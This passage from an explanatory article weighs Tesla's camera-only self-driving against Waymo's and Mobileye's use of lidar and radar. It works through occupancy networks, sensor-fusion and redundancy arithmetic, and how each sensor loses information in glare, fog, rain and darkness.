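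Camera-based detection had been becoming more competitive with lidar for some time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University says he and his colleagues made it much more accurate in 2019 by converting depth estimates into a point cloud like lidar's. Karpathy has said Tesla used this "pseudo-lidar" technique. Weinberger thinks Tesla's network relies on learned cues rather than on comparing two views, because the cars' front cameras are too close together to triangulate well.

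Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR develops camera systems that do triangulate, objects in the same article that learned depth is unreliable when the cues are ambiguous. His example is an adult at 50 m and a child at 25 m. If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, an adult 1.8 m tall and a child 0.9 m tall both span 72 pixels at those distances. On a flat road, the network can tell them apart by the position of their feet. If the camera is 1.4 m above the ground, the child's feet are 112 pixels below the horizon and the adult's are 56. If a parked car hides their feet, or the road slopes, the network has to use weaker cues such as body proportions, or wait for movement.

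### Marking filled space without naming it

A network that puts boxes around cars and people can miss an object that fits none of its categories. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, explained how Tesla tried to detect such objects.

His team began by labelling each pixel as drivable or not. These labels were a poor guide to distance because so much of the road is squeezed into the rows of pixels near the horizon. With the lens and camera height above, the road between 100 m and 200 m ahead fits into 14 rows. If the network misplaces the base of an obstacle at 200 m by one row, its estimated distance is off by roughly 15 m.

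Estimating a depth for every pixel worked better up close, but further away the results were inconsistent, and straight walls came out wavy. Each camera also produced its own depth map, and the maps were hard to join. The estimates blurred together at the edges of objects. If a van is 20 m away and the wall behind it is 40 m away, some pixels along the van's outline may come out at 30 m, which puts solid points in empty air.

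Tesla's solution was an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cubes, or voxels, and estimates the probability that each one contains something. The software first corrects the images from all eight cameras for differences in lenses and mounting, and a network turns each image into features. The system then gathers the relevant features from all eight images for each position around the car, much as BEVFormer does for each cell of its bird's-eye-view grid, but with height as well. To save computing time, it does this coarsely first and then fills in finer detail.

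The result is a single 3D occupancy grid, with no separate maps to join. Because the grid includes height, it can mark a bridge as solid and the space beneath it as empty. In 2022 the network ran in under 10 milliseconds on the car's computer, while the cameras produced a new frame about every 28 milliseconds.

Tesla at first intended the grid only for fixed objects such as walls and trees, and used another network for vehicles and people. In testing, the company came across a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The other network classified it as a truck while it was moving, but no longer classified it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. People in Halloween costumes and mannequins in ordinary clothes caused similar trouble. Elluswamy called sorting them all correctly "an impossible fight", and his team put everything solid into the same grid, whether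 it moved or not.

The network also estimates each voxel's velocity, which Elluswamy calls occupancy flow, so that the planner can allow for moving objects. If the car is following another at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m, a planner that treated the space 30 m ahead as permanently full would brake. To estimate velocity, the network stores features from recent frames, shifts them to allow for the car's own movement, and compares them. It can then predict that in one second the car ahead will be 55 m from the following car's present position, and that the gap will still be 30 m.

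The network also estimates what the cameras can't see, such as a kerb behind a parked car. The same grid shows which parts of a crossing road are hidden, and by what, so the planner can edge the car forward until the cameras can see them.

Tesla trains the network with automatic labels and a second method based on neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a 3D scene from many photographs. Software uses the network's 3D estimate to calculate what another camera, or the same camera at another moment, should have recorded. A mismatch with the real image signals an error in the estimate, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Glare, raindrops and dirt on the windscreen can spoil this comparison, so Tesla also compares learned features, which are less affected than raw colours.

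An occupancy network can detect an obstacle without identifying it, but it still has to find evidence of the obstacle in the images. A lidar gets an echo from a mattress on the road even if its developers never considered mattresses, whereas an occupancy network infers that the space is full from patterns it learned from other objects. This will probably work well for a mattress in daylight, and less well for something that looks very much like the road.

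### From video to controls

Tesla has since moved to the single end-to-end network that Miller describes. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) estimated that 30 seconds of video and other inputs comes to about two billion tokens, the units of data that the network processes. Eight 5-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second would record about 43 billion pixels in that time. The network has to reduce its input to two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration, each time it issues a pair of commands.

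His main reason for the change was that engineers could not write down good driving as rules. He showed a car steering into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. To program that by hand, someone would have to assign numbers to the unpleasantness of driving through the puddle and the risk of using the oncoming lane, and both would change with speed and visibility. He also argued that a separate perception stage loses information. For example, a list of objects may have no way to record that a dark line on the road is probably a crack but could be a cable.

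The network still produces the occupancy grid as an extra output. Engineers can also have the network identify traffic lights and road edges, or explain a decision in words. These outputs help with training and finding faults, although Elluswamy said that only the control commands matter in the end. To test a new version, Tesla replays old failures in a second network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. In one replay, the newer version began moving away from a pedestrian much earlier than the original had.

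Waymo tried the same tools and concluded that they did not offer enough safety guarantees, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A network's explanation in words offers limited reassurance, because it may not match the calculation that moved the steering wheel. But these concerns are about end-to-end networks and have little to do with sensors. A developer could feed lidar into such a network, as MOJITO does, or build a camera-only car with separate perception and planning.

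### "Not a sensor problem"

In January 2026 Elluswamy said, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" (Finviz, 2026). He said that cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is extracting it.

Three examples from his 2025 talk support this. In one, a Tesla waits while a line of chickens crosses the road, and in another it backs up and drives around geese that are standing still. Lidar would have given the distance to each bird within centimetres, but distance was not the hard part. In the third, a car ahead on a highway starts to spin, and the Tesla is already braking at about 4 m/s² before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The network had to predict the bounce, and a more exact measurement of the spinning car's position would have added little.

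The claim is much weaker for objects that a camera can barely detect, and Musk gave an example. In October 2026 Tesla extended its Austin robotaxi hours from 10 pm to 11 pm, and he said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, replies that this is a textbook weakness of cameras and that lidar works the same at midnight as at noon.

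Better software can help detect the kitten, but only up to some distance. At 30 m, a kitten 25 cm long and 15 cm high covers about 170 pixels of the example camera. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel, so averaging over all 170 reduces it by a factor of about 13, and a network can detect a contrast far too faint to show in any single pixel. At 60 m the kitten covers about 40 pixels, and the factor falls to about 6. Beyond some distance the difference between kitten and road is lost in the noise, and no network can recover it. Elluswamy may be right that most of the remaining errors are errors of understanding, but his examples can't show how often each kind of error occurs.

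### Sensor contention

Musk goes further and says that extra sensors make a car less safe. In August 2025 Uber's chief executive said that solid-state lidar cost $500 and asked why a developer would leave it out (Teslarati). In a reply quoted by Electrek (2025), Musk wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which one wins when they disagree with the cameras. He added that this ambiguity was why Waymos could not drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to make them safer.

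Karpathy said in 2021 that Tesla's vision system had become so much better than its radar that the radar was "starting to contribute noise". HackMD's *Tesla Vision*, a set of informal notes on one of his talks, mentions manhole covers that set off emergency braking because they returned a stronger radar echo than the car in front, and bridges that made the car slow down unnecessarily.

Simple rules for settling conflicts between sensors cause harm. Suppose the cameras cause one needless stop in 10,000 miles and the radar causes ten. A car that brakes whenever either reports an obstacle will make about 11 needless stops, nearly all of them because of the radar. If the car brakes only when both agree, most of those stops disappear, but it misses every obstacle that either sensor misses. If each sensor independently overlooks 1% of stopped vehicles, the car will fail to brake for about 2%.

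But developers don't have to use such simple rules. Miller notes that Tesla's early radar was a separate stream that could override the rest of the system, whereas modern fusion networks learn how much weight to give each sensor in each place. Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of Zoox, told Templeton that every input has noise and that good fusion can extract the signal. Two of Tesla's own cameras can also give conflicting readings of an object, and its engineers responded by training a network to combine all eight cameras rather than by removing one.

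Disagreement between sensors is also useful, because it shows that at least one reading is wrong. A car with only one kind of sensor has fewer disagreements partly because it has fewer ways of detecting a mistake.

Musk's example about highways was wrong. Futurism pointed out at the time that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, although with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers. Templeton reported in 2022 that many Tesla owners were complaining of more needless braking after the company removed radar, the opposite of what Musk's argument implies. Their complaints are weak evidence, though, because Tesla was also changing its software.

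### The cost of each added part

Musk likes to say that "the best part is no part", because it costs nothing and can't go wrong. Karpathy argues, in Templeton's summary, that a sensor's price is the smaller part of its cost. Someone also has to source, install and calibrate it. When a supplier changes the part, engineers have to adapt the software and perhaps collect new training data. Each sensor also needs its own code and data pipeline, and the people who maintain these could be improving the vision system instead. Researchers cite drift of half a degree or more for sensors in deployed vehicles, which suggests that calibration is a real burden, although the cameras in an eight-camera car need calibrating too.

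Karpathy also objected to lidar because he said developers who use it must first scan every street, then draw in the lanes and traffic lights, and then keep the maps up to date, which he called "unscalable". He said a general vision system is harder to build but could in principle work anywhere on Earth. However, whether to use detailed maps is a separate choice from whether to use lidar. Lidar measures the distance to a parked van whether or not anyone has mapped the street, and a camera-only car can use a map. Templeton adds that a large fleet like Tesla's would be an excellent way to make maps and keep them up to date.

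Templeton answered the general argument about complexity in 2022, writing that "a theoretically simpler solution that doesn't yet work" is not simpler than a complicated one that does. No camera-only car was then carrying passengers without a supervisor. Tesla's now do, so his reply is much weaker, and the argument is now about how safely they do it. His other point, that a carmaker and a taxi company have different reasons to save money, still holds. He estimates that every part adds two to five times its own cost to a car's list price, which matters a great deal to a company selling cars to families. A robotaxi carries paying passengers for much of the day and can earn back the cost of an expensive sensor.

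### Cheap cars and rare events

The last argument is that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, and each car can send back video for training. Weinberger gives the example of 500,000 new cars, all collecting data as their owners drive. According to Miller, Tesla had gathered over a billion miles of data from cars with its driver-assistance system by 2019, while Waymo had about 10 million.

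The difference matters most for rare events. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would turn up about 100 times in a billion miles, but only about once in 10 million. A network can learn much more from 100 examples than from one. Elluswamy pointed out in 2025 that developers can't easily stage such events either, because the positions and speeds of every vehicle have to be right. He described selecting the clips worth training on from 500 years of driving, which is more than Tesla could ever store.

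Weinberger sees a limit to this. "Eventually you have unique cases," he told IEEE Spectrum, and nobody can train for those in advance. Something that happens once in 10 billion miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in a billion miles of data, yet a large enough fleet will eventually encounter it. Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision researcher at ETH Zurich, says in the same article that making ten times fewer mistakes takes "a gigantic effort" and adding more data won't be enough. Both were speaking in 2021, and Tesla has since found ways to extend its data. Its video-generating network can alter a recorded drive so that another car cuts across the road, creating a rare event that no customer encountered. Engineers, or other software, still have to identify what might go wrong.

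The size of the fleet also depends on what the cars cost, so using only cameras helps a manufacturer build a larger fleet only while other sensors are expensive. If lidar became cheap enough for ordinary cars, a manufacturer could collect just as much video, along with distance measurements.

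## The case for several kinds of sensor

Developers that use several kinds of sensor give different reasons for doing so. Waymo merges the readings from all its sensors into one picture, which it considers more accurate than a picture from any single sensor. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, builds one system with cameras and another with radar and lidar, and keeps them separate so that each can detect what the other misses. It sells the camera system alone for cars with a driver watching the road, and adds radar and lidar for cars without one.

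### Three sensors, one picture

When Waymo (2020) introduced its previous set of sensors, it wrote that no single type could provide enough detail in all the conditions its cars drive in. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says, "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough." Radar, for example, works through heavy rain, fog or dust that can blind a camera. Waymo also treats its detailed street map as an input, and the map helps most when visibility is poor.

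Dmitri Dolgov gave a physical reason for using several kinds of sensor in a 2026 talk at a school for start-up founders. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes him calling cameras "passive", meaning that they depend on light from elsewhere and get worse in darkness and glare. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so they work just as well in those conditions. He accepted that more sensors also mean "higher complexity".

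Dolgov said the three sensors are "not backups to each other," according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). The system passes each sensor's data through its own encoder and fuses the results into a single view, which lets it use weak evidence that separate detectors would discard.

Dolgov illustrated the benefit with recordings from Waymo's cars. In one from a Phoenix dust storm, the camera shows almost nothing while the lidar detects a pedestrian at the roadside. In other clips, people climb over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chase dogs across an unlit street. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, showed similar clips at a 2025 conference. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes lidar detecting people about to jump into the road whom the cameras had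 missed.

These recordings show that lidar sometimes detects people whom the cameras miss, but not how often, because Waymo chose which recordings to present, just as Elluswamy chose his examples of chickens and geese. A night-time picture that looks black to an audience may also contain enough contrast for a neural network to detect a person.

Waymo has made a controlled comparison, which is better evidence. Thirumalai told Axios that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Axios reports no figures, though, and the result depends on Waymo's software as well as its sensors. A team that had worked only with cameras for ten years might lose less by leaving out the other two.

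Waymo has also built a camera-only driving model, EMMA. Dolgov told Stripe co-founder John Collison in a podcast interview that EMMA drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. The lack of lidar is only one possible reason for the shortfall. EMMA can also process only a few image frames, as Mathews notes, so it is a poor stand-in for Tesla's network, which uses many seconds of video from eight cameras.

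### Where better software stops helping

Dolgov's main argument against relying on cameras is that the car's safety stops improving too early. Some failures happen because the software misinterprets what the sensors recorded, but others happen because the sensors didn't record enough, and better software can't prevent those. As Thirumalai told Axios, "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much."

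Suppose software errors cause one dangerous failure every 10,000 miles, and the cameras' failure to record enough information causes another every million miles. If engineers repeatedly cut software errors by 90%, the car becomes safer quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the failures caused by missing information remain.

| Miles per software failure | Miles per sensing failure | Miles per failure of either kind |
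|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 91,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 909,000 |

The limit is hard to predict from early progress. An engineer who saw only the first two rows would expect the last to reach several million miles. Dolgov describes reliability as an "exponential ladder of nines", in which each step, say from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. He warns developers against choosing the technology that improves fastest at first and assuming it will keep improving at that rate.

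Elluswamy could accept all of this and still be right about cameras. If cameras fail to capture enough information only once in a billion miles, software will remain the main problem for a long time. Tesla can also reduce sensing failures without lidar by fitting better cameras, slowing down when visibility is poor, or keeping its cars off the road late at night, as it does in Austin. To settle the dispute, someone would have to count failures by cause over many millions of miles.

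### When nobody can take over

A driverless car has to reach a safe stop by itself after any likely failure, and this can take a while. Braking from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 m. On a freeway, stopping in the lane may be more dangerous than continuing to the next exit.

Waymo therefore duplicates many of the car's systems. A second computer runs in the background and can stop the car if the first one fails. The steering and brakes have backups, the critical systems have independent power supplies, and separate collision-avoidance systems can slow the car if the main system doesn't respond.

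Waymo's sensors do act as backups when one fails, despite Dolgov's remark. He pointed out that a single leaf on a sensor can stop a robot completely, and showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

A vision-only developer can answer that a second camera elsewhere on the car would also solve the problem of the leaf. Dolgov more or less concedes this. *Waymo's co-ceo presents on AI driving*, a forum post with excerpts from his talk, quotes him as saying that redundancy "does not necessarily mean multiple sensing modalities". He argues that a developer who needs a backup anyway might as well choose one with different physical weaknesses. A second camera helps with a leaf but gets no more light than the first on a dark road, whereas lidar helps in both cases.

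### Starting with more sensors and removing some

Waymo tries to "work backwards from that safety bar", Thirumalai said in an interview described by Jain (2026) in *Waymo Says Bar Higher Than Human Driving For Autonomy*. The company decides how safe the car must be, fits the sensors needed to meet that standard, and then looks for ways to make them cheaper or remove some. Its sixth-generation system has a total of 23 cameras, lidars and radars, down from 40.

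| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |

Waymo (2024) gives all three new figures. For the older cars, Waymo confirms the 29 cameras, and its 2020 description includes one lidar system on the roof and four around the sides. The older radar count comes from Jain and fits the 42% cut in the total that Electrek reports.

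Sixteen of the 17 sensors that Waymo removed were cameras. Each of its new cameras has more than three times as many pixels as a 5-megapixel one, so Waymo can cover the car's surroundings with fewer of them. It still uses both lidar and radar.

Starting with more sensors also lets a developer test what each one contributes. Engineers can record a drive with every sensor, replay it with one left out, and list the objects the software now misses. A car without lidar can't record what lidar would have detected. Tesla's engineers could only compare their vision network with radar because the cars still had radar at the time.

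Thirumalai does not rule out a simpler car. At the 2025 conference, he said that if someone matched Waymo's safety at its scale with a different system, "that's great. We'll take that."

Karpathy objected in 2019 that lidar makes early progress too easy. According to Miller, Karpathy called it "ultimately a crutch" that gives "a false sense of progress". Engineers who can measure every distance with a laser have less reason to work on the harder problem of understanding video. Dolgov has much the same objection to cameras, which he thinks bring quick early gains and then a plateau.

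So far, lidar does not seem to have held Waymo back. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, while Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July. But Karpathy wanted a system that could drive anywhere, and Waymo still maps each new area in detail before driving there.

### The "false summit"

Waymo also disputes Tesla's route to driverless cars. The last of the ten lessons it published in August 2026 is that "Simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit." A false summit is a ridge that looks like the top of the mountain from below. Waymo names no company, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* points out that Tesla is attempting this with Full Self-Driving.

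Waymo thinks developers must build a system specifically to run without a driver, test it on closed courses, and then improve it by driving with nobody behind the wheel. It says human supervisors can hide problems without meaning to. If a driver brakes for a cyclist before the software reacts, the developer can't be sure whether the software would have braked in time.

This argument is about development and testing and has little to do with sensors. It would apply equally to a supervised car with five lidars, and a company could design a camera-only robotaxi from scratch.

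Tesla's best reply is that its robotaxis already carry passengers without supervision, using technology that grew out of driver assistance. But their 380,000 miles are too few to show how safe they are. After n miles without a serious crash, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per n miles. Even with no serious crashes in 380,000 miles, that limit would be about one per 127,000 miles, and human drivers do far better than that.

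### Two systems that each drive alone

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* distinguishes between complementary and redundant sensors. Complementary sensors each measure part of a scene and software combines the parts, while redundant sensors can each measure the whole scene alone. For redundancy, Mobileye has one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar, and requires each to build its own model of everything relevant around the car.

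Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. It then put both systems in a single car, the version it planned to use for robotaxis, and filmed that car driving through Jerusalem at night. To make the radar and lidar system good enough, the company developed an imaging radar with enough vertical resolution to recognize a stationary vehicle under a bridge.

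Mobileye's case for separating the channels is mostly arithmetic. SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car* quotes a comparison with two electronic devices. The chance that both crash at once is probably "the product of the probabilities that each device crashes on its own". Mobileye applies the same rule to the chance p of missing a critical object:

p(both miss) = p(cameras miss) × p(radar and lidar miss)

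Mobileye wants driverless cars to be several orders of magnitude safer than human drivers, so this example uses a target of one missed object in 100 million hours of driving. If a car meets one object an hour that it will hit unless it detects it, a single fused system must miss no more than one object in 100 million. Two independent channels can each miss one in 10,000, because both will miss the same object only once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, objects.

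Under the statistical rule of three, a developer would need about 300 million hours without a miss to validate the fused system, but only 30,000 hours for each separate channel. A thousand test cars driving day and night would take 34 years to cover 300 million hours, and a little over a day to cover 30,000.

These figures agree with Mobileye's own, which are tens of thousands of hours for separate channels and hundreds of millions for a fused system. Mobileye adds that a fused system would need that much data again for every software update. Engineers can replay old recordings through new software instead of driving all those hours again, but they would still need hundreds of millions of recorded hours and a reliable way to tell what was really on the road.

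The multiplication is valid only if the two channels fail independently, and it covers only missed obstacles. The car benefits from both channels only if it responds when either one detects an obstacle, so their false alarms add up. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, so the calculation leaves out most needless braking.

The second channel also provides no backup for reading traffic lights. Mobileye uses more than one method within each channel. Its camera software, for example, detects vehicles both by their appearance and by triangulation between cameras. This can catch some software errors, but it does not protect against losing the image.

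Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says separate channels have another advantage, because if one fails, the other can keep driving. He says a car with low-level fusion "needs to cease driving immediately". That claim about fusion is too strong, since Waymo's car with the branch kept driving, and developers can train fused networks to cope with a missing sensor. Keeping the channels separate also loses weak evidence, as late fusion usually does.

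The best reply from supporters of vision-only systems is that a company with a very large fleet may be able to collect hundreds of millions of hours of driving. If each of the 1.48 million subscribers to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) used it for 200 hours a year, they would drive a total of 296 million hours a year. Tesla would still have to work out which of the drivers' interventions had prevented a crash, and it changes the software often. But it could collect the hours more easily than a company with a thousand test cars.

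### Cameras first, lidar for driverless cars

Mobileye calls the camera channel the "backbone" of its car. Because that channel can drive the car on its own, Mobileye also offers it as SuperVision, a hands-free driver-assistance system. Mobileye adds the radar and lidar channel when the car has to drive without a human.

The same arithmetic explains the order if we treat the driver as the second channel. If the cameras miss something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 misses, the car crashes about once in a million hours. Without a driver, it crashes once in 10,000 hours. A radar and lidar channel that independently misses one object in 10,000 would reduce the crash rate to once in 100 million hours, so it would more than replace the driver.

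A carmaker might also add lidar before it removes the driver altogether, because drivers with their hands off the wheel may pay less attention. In the same calculation, if they catch only 80 out of 100 misses, the car crashes once in 50,000 hours, 20 times as often as with the attentive driver.

Selling the camera system first brings in money and data while the driverless version is still in development. Mobileye uses data from billions of miles driven by customers to test its detectors offline. Because the channels are separate, engineers can later add radar and lidar without retraining the camera system. However, the radar and lidar channel has much less data to learn from, because customers' camera-only cars don't record lidar data.

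Waymo's Dolgov accepts part of this plan, the use of cameras alone for driver assistance, but he doesn't believe that supervised cars will naturally evolve into robotaxis. This criticism applies less to Mobileye than to Tesla, because Mobileye adds an independent system when it removes the driver. But its camera system would still have developed largely with people supervising it.

Tesla could reply that a camera system good enough to drive alone may soon need no help, and that money spent on a second channel could go into improving the first. Tesla began its robotaxi service with the Model Y, which it also sells to ordinary customers, so progress on robotaxis can benefit customers' cars, and vice versa. If cameras prove sufficient, a software update could make many Teslas driverless, while owners of cars with only Mobileye's camera system would need new hardware. A carmaker that planned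 for lidar is better placed if cameras prove insufficient, provided it designed the car with room for the sensors, the wiring and a more powerful computer.

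## What each sensor misses

A carmaker that leaves room for lidar will need it only if lidar or radar can supply information that cameras cannot. Cameras, lidar and radar all lose information in some conditions, and the physical cause largely determines whether another sensor can supply what is missing.

### Cameras

Glare overloads a camera's pixels. Each pixel can hold only so much charge, and once it is full, more light doesn't change its reading, so a low sun ahead turns part of the picture plain white. Light also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, which spreads a haze over the rest. If a dark car is half as bright as the road behind it, and the haze adds ten times the road's brightness to both, the car appears only about 5% darker than the road. Cameras that combine long and short exposures avoid most of the white patches. Software can subtract an even haze, but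 not the random noise that the extra light adds. Sun glare is one of the conditions in the US investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

In darkness a camera collects too little light. Photons arrive at random, and the number a pixel collects varies by about its square root, so the noise is 1% with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. A pedestrian 80 m away gets a quarter as much light from the headlights as one 40 m away and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera receives a sixteenth as much light from her. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs the picture. During a 30-millisecond exposure, a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 0.6 m, enough to smear a post 20 m ahead and 2 m to one side across 6 pixels of the example camera.

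Even in daylight, a camera can miss an object whose colour and brightness match the background, such as a white trailer against a bright sky. The distance to an unfamiliar object may be hard to judge even when the object is easy to see. If a network estimated distance from apparent size and mistook a quad bike 1.2 m wide for a car 1.8 m wide, it would place the quad bike 50% too far away.

Fog weakens the light from an object and scatters other light into the lens. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated drives in fog, uses a standard definition of visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. Contrast falls exponentially, so at distance d in fog with visibility V the fraction left is

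C = e^(−3d/V)

In fog that limits visibility to 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image, and one 150 m away keeps about 1%. Dust and smoke have much the same effect.

Water and dirt can also settle on the camera itself. A drop on the lens is too close to be in focus, so it blurs a patch of the picture much larger than the drop. Wipers clear the glass in front of a camera behind the windscreen, but a camera on the side of the car usually has no wiper.

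### Lidar

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that returns is the square of the fraction that survives one crossing. With 100 m visibility, an object 50 m away returns about 5% of its clear-air echo, and one 100 m away returns about 0.25%. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review, lists much smaller losses of 50 to 100 decibels per kilometre when visibility is below 50 m, where the formula behind these figures gives at least 260. The formula is probably more accurate for most fog, because the droplets are larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and lidar and scatter the two about equally.

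Rain weakens the signal less than fog does on the way to the object and back. The same review puts the loss in heavy rain at 1 to 2 decibels per kilometre, which would weaken an echo from 100 m away by less than 10%. *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect* attributes the difference to the number of drops. A cubic metre of fog contains about a million droplets, a thousand times as many as a cubic metre of rain.

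Fog also sends back echoes. Most lidars report only the two or three strongest echoes from each pulse, so when there is fog near the car, they can leave out a weaker echo from a vehicle behind it. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar in an outdoor car park, used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between, and recorded the whole returning signal. They then checked whether the vehicle's echo was among the strongest.

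| Strength of the vehicle's echo, compared with clear air | Beams with the vehicle among the two strongest echoes |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 79.7% |
| 40% to 70% | 53.4% |
| Below 40% | 25.5% |

In the thickest fog, even a lidar that reports three echoes would have detected the vehicle with only 34.9% of the beams aimed at it. That is a severe loss, but the researchers' lidar aims nearly 8,000 beams at the back of a car 15 m away, so it would still get more than 2,500 points from the car, mixed in with false points from the fog. At 100 m, it would aim fewer than 200 beams at the same car. Ikeda and colleagues want to train software on the whole signal to recover the weaker echoes, so better AI may improve lidar in fog as well as cameras.

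Lidar models also differ widely. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* compared three of them outdoors. A Blickfeld lidar began to report false points in the air when visibility dropped below 2,500 m, which most drivers would not call fog. An Ouster began at 800 m, and a Velodyne reported almost none at any visibility. But a lidar that reports few false points may be discarding weak echoes, including some from real objects.

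Lidar's laser light also reflects off snowflakes and spray from other vehicles. Dense spray behind a truck can return enough points to look solid, and software that deletes those points may also delete the points from a motorcyclist riding through it.

Some surfaces return very little of a lidar's light even in clear air. An echo's strength is proportional to the fraction of light the surface reflects and falls with the square of the distance, so the maximum range is proportional to the square root of that fraction. A lidar that can detect a white van reflecting 80% of the light at 200 m can detect a black coat reflecting 5% at only 50 m. Polished paint and glass act like mirrors and reflect most of the beam away from the car. If the beam then hits another object and returns by the same route, the lidar places that object behind the paint or glass.

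Rain and wider viewing angles make these losses worse. Choe, Cho and Chung (2023), in *Performance Verification of Autonomous Driving LiDAR Sensors under Rainfall Conditions in Darkroom*, aimed a 32-beam lidar at reference materials, traffic signs and road surfaces 10 to 30 m away, in artificial rain of up to 40 mm an hour. The echoes generally weakened as distance, rain and viewing angle increased.

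The effect of a wet cover on a lidar depends on the lidar's wavelength. Most car lidars use infrared light at 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and safety rules allow much more power at 1,550 because that light doesn't reach the retina. But according to the figures in *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*, water absorbs the longer wavelength about 144 times as strongly. If a pulse passes through 1 mm of water on the way out and again on the way back, 98% of the light gets through at 905 nanometres and 12% at 1,550.

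Mud or ice on a lidar's window blocks some of the beams. The sensor can also pick up another lidar's pulses and record points where there is nothing. Cameras avoid this kind of interference because they don't send out a signal.

### Radar

Radar's 4 mm waves are at least a hundred times longer than a fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. FogDrive therefore adds fog to its camera and lidar data but not to its radar data. Raindrops are much closer in size to radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal and adds unwanted echoes, though car radars usually have power to spare. Water or dirt on the radar's cover also weakens the signal.

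Most of radar's failures happen because it measures direction coarsely. A pedestrian typically returns a much weaker echo than a car. If she stands beside a parked truck, at the same distance and within the same 2 degrees of the radar's view, the truck's echo can hide hers completely.

Metal barriers and tunnel walls reflect radio waves like mirrors, which creates ghost echoes. If a barrier is 3 m to the right of the radar, a car 40 m straight ahead can produce a second echo 6 m to the right of the real car. This ghost is on the far side of the barrier, so software that knows where the barrier is can often discard it. Two walls may create several ghosts, some of which can appear in the self-driving car's own lane.

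Radar has trouble distinguishing stopped vehicles from harmless stationary objects. When a car drives at 30 m/s, a manhole cover, an overhead sign and a stopped truck ahead all approach it at 30 m/s, so radar's precise speed measurement can't separate them. To keep cars from braking for every sign, developers of older systems often made the software ignore stationary echoes, including some from stopped vehicles.

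Measuring height helps, but only up to a certain distance. The underside of a bridge 4.5 m above the radar is 2.6 degrees above horizontal at 100 m and 1.3 degrees at 200 m. A radar that resolves 2 degrees vertically could separate the bridge from a truck beneath it at 100 m but not at 200 m. By 100 m, a car travelling at 30 m/s has to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop in time. An imaging radar that resolves 1 degree can separate the bridge and the truck at about 250 m.

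### Faults inside the sensors

A sensor can also break or wear out. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by cause into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these, which they call synergistic. Glare and fog belong to the environmental category, although strictly speaking they are limits of a working sensor. The car industry covers such limits in a separate safety standard from the one for broken parts.

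| Sensor | Examples of hardware faults |
|---|---|
| Camera | Cracked lens, dead pixels, stripes across the image, wrong colours, overheating |
| Lidar | Fading laser, less sensitive detector, worn scanner, loose mirror, leaking seal |
| Radar | Weaker amplifier, failed antenna elements, packaging warped by heat |

Gradual wear in a sensor is harder to notice than complete failure. If a lidar's laser loses half its power, its maximum range falls by about 29%, for example from 200 m to 141 m, but nearby objects still look the same.

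Software inside the sensor can fail as well. A radar that processes its signals too slowly, for example, produces an outdated list of objects. Faults can also compound each other, as when a lidar with a worn scanner operates in fog and has both fewer beams and weaker echoes. A lidar's laser can even permanently burn out pixels in a camera.

The researchers also published a toolkit for adding artificial faults to recorded data, with 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. These numbers don't measure how often each sensor fails, and the shorter radar list partly reflects how little research there is on radar faults.

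### Tests in fog, rain and snow

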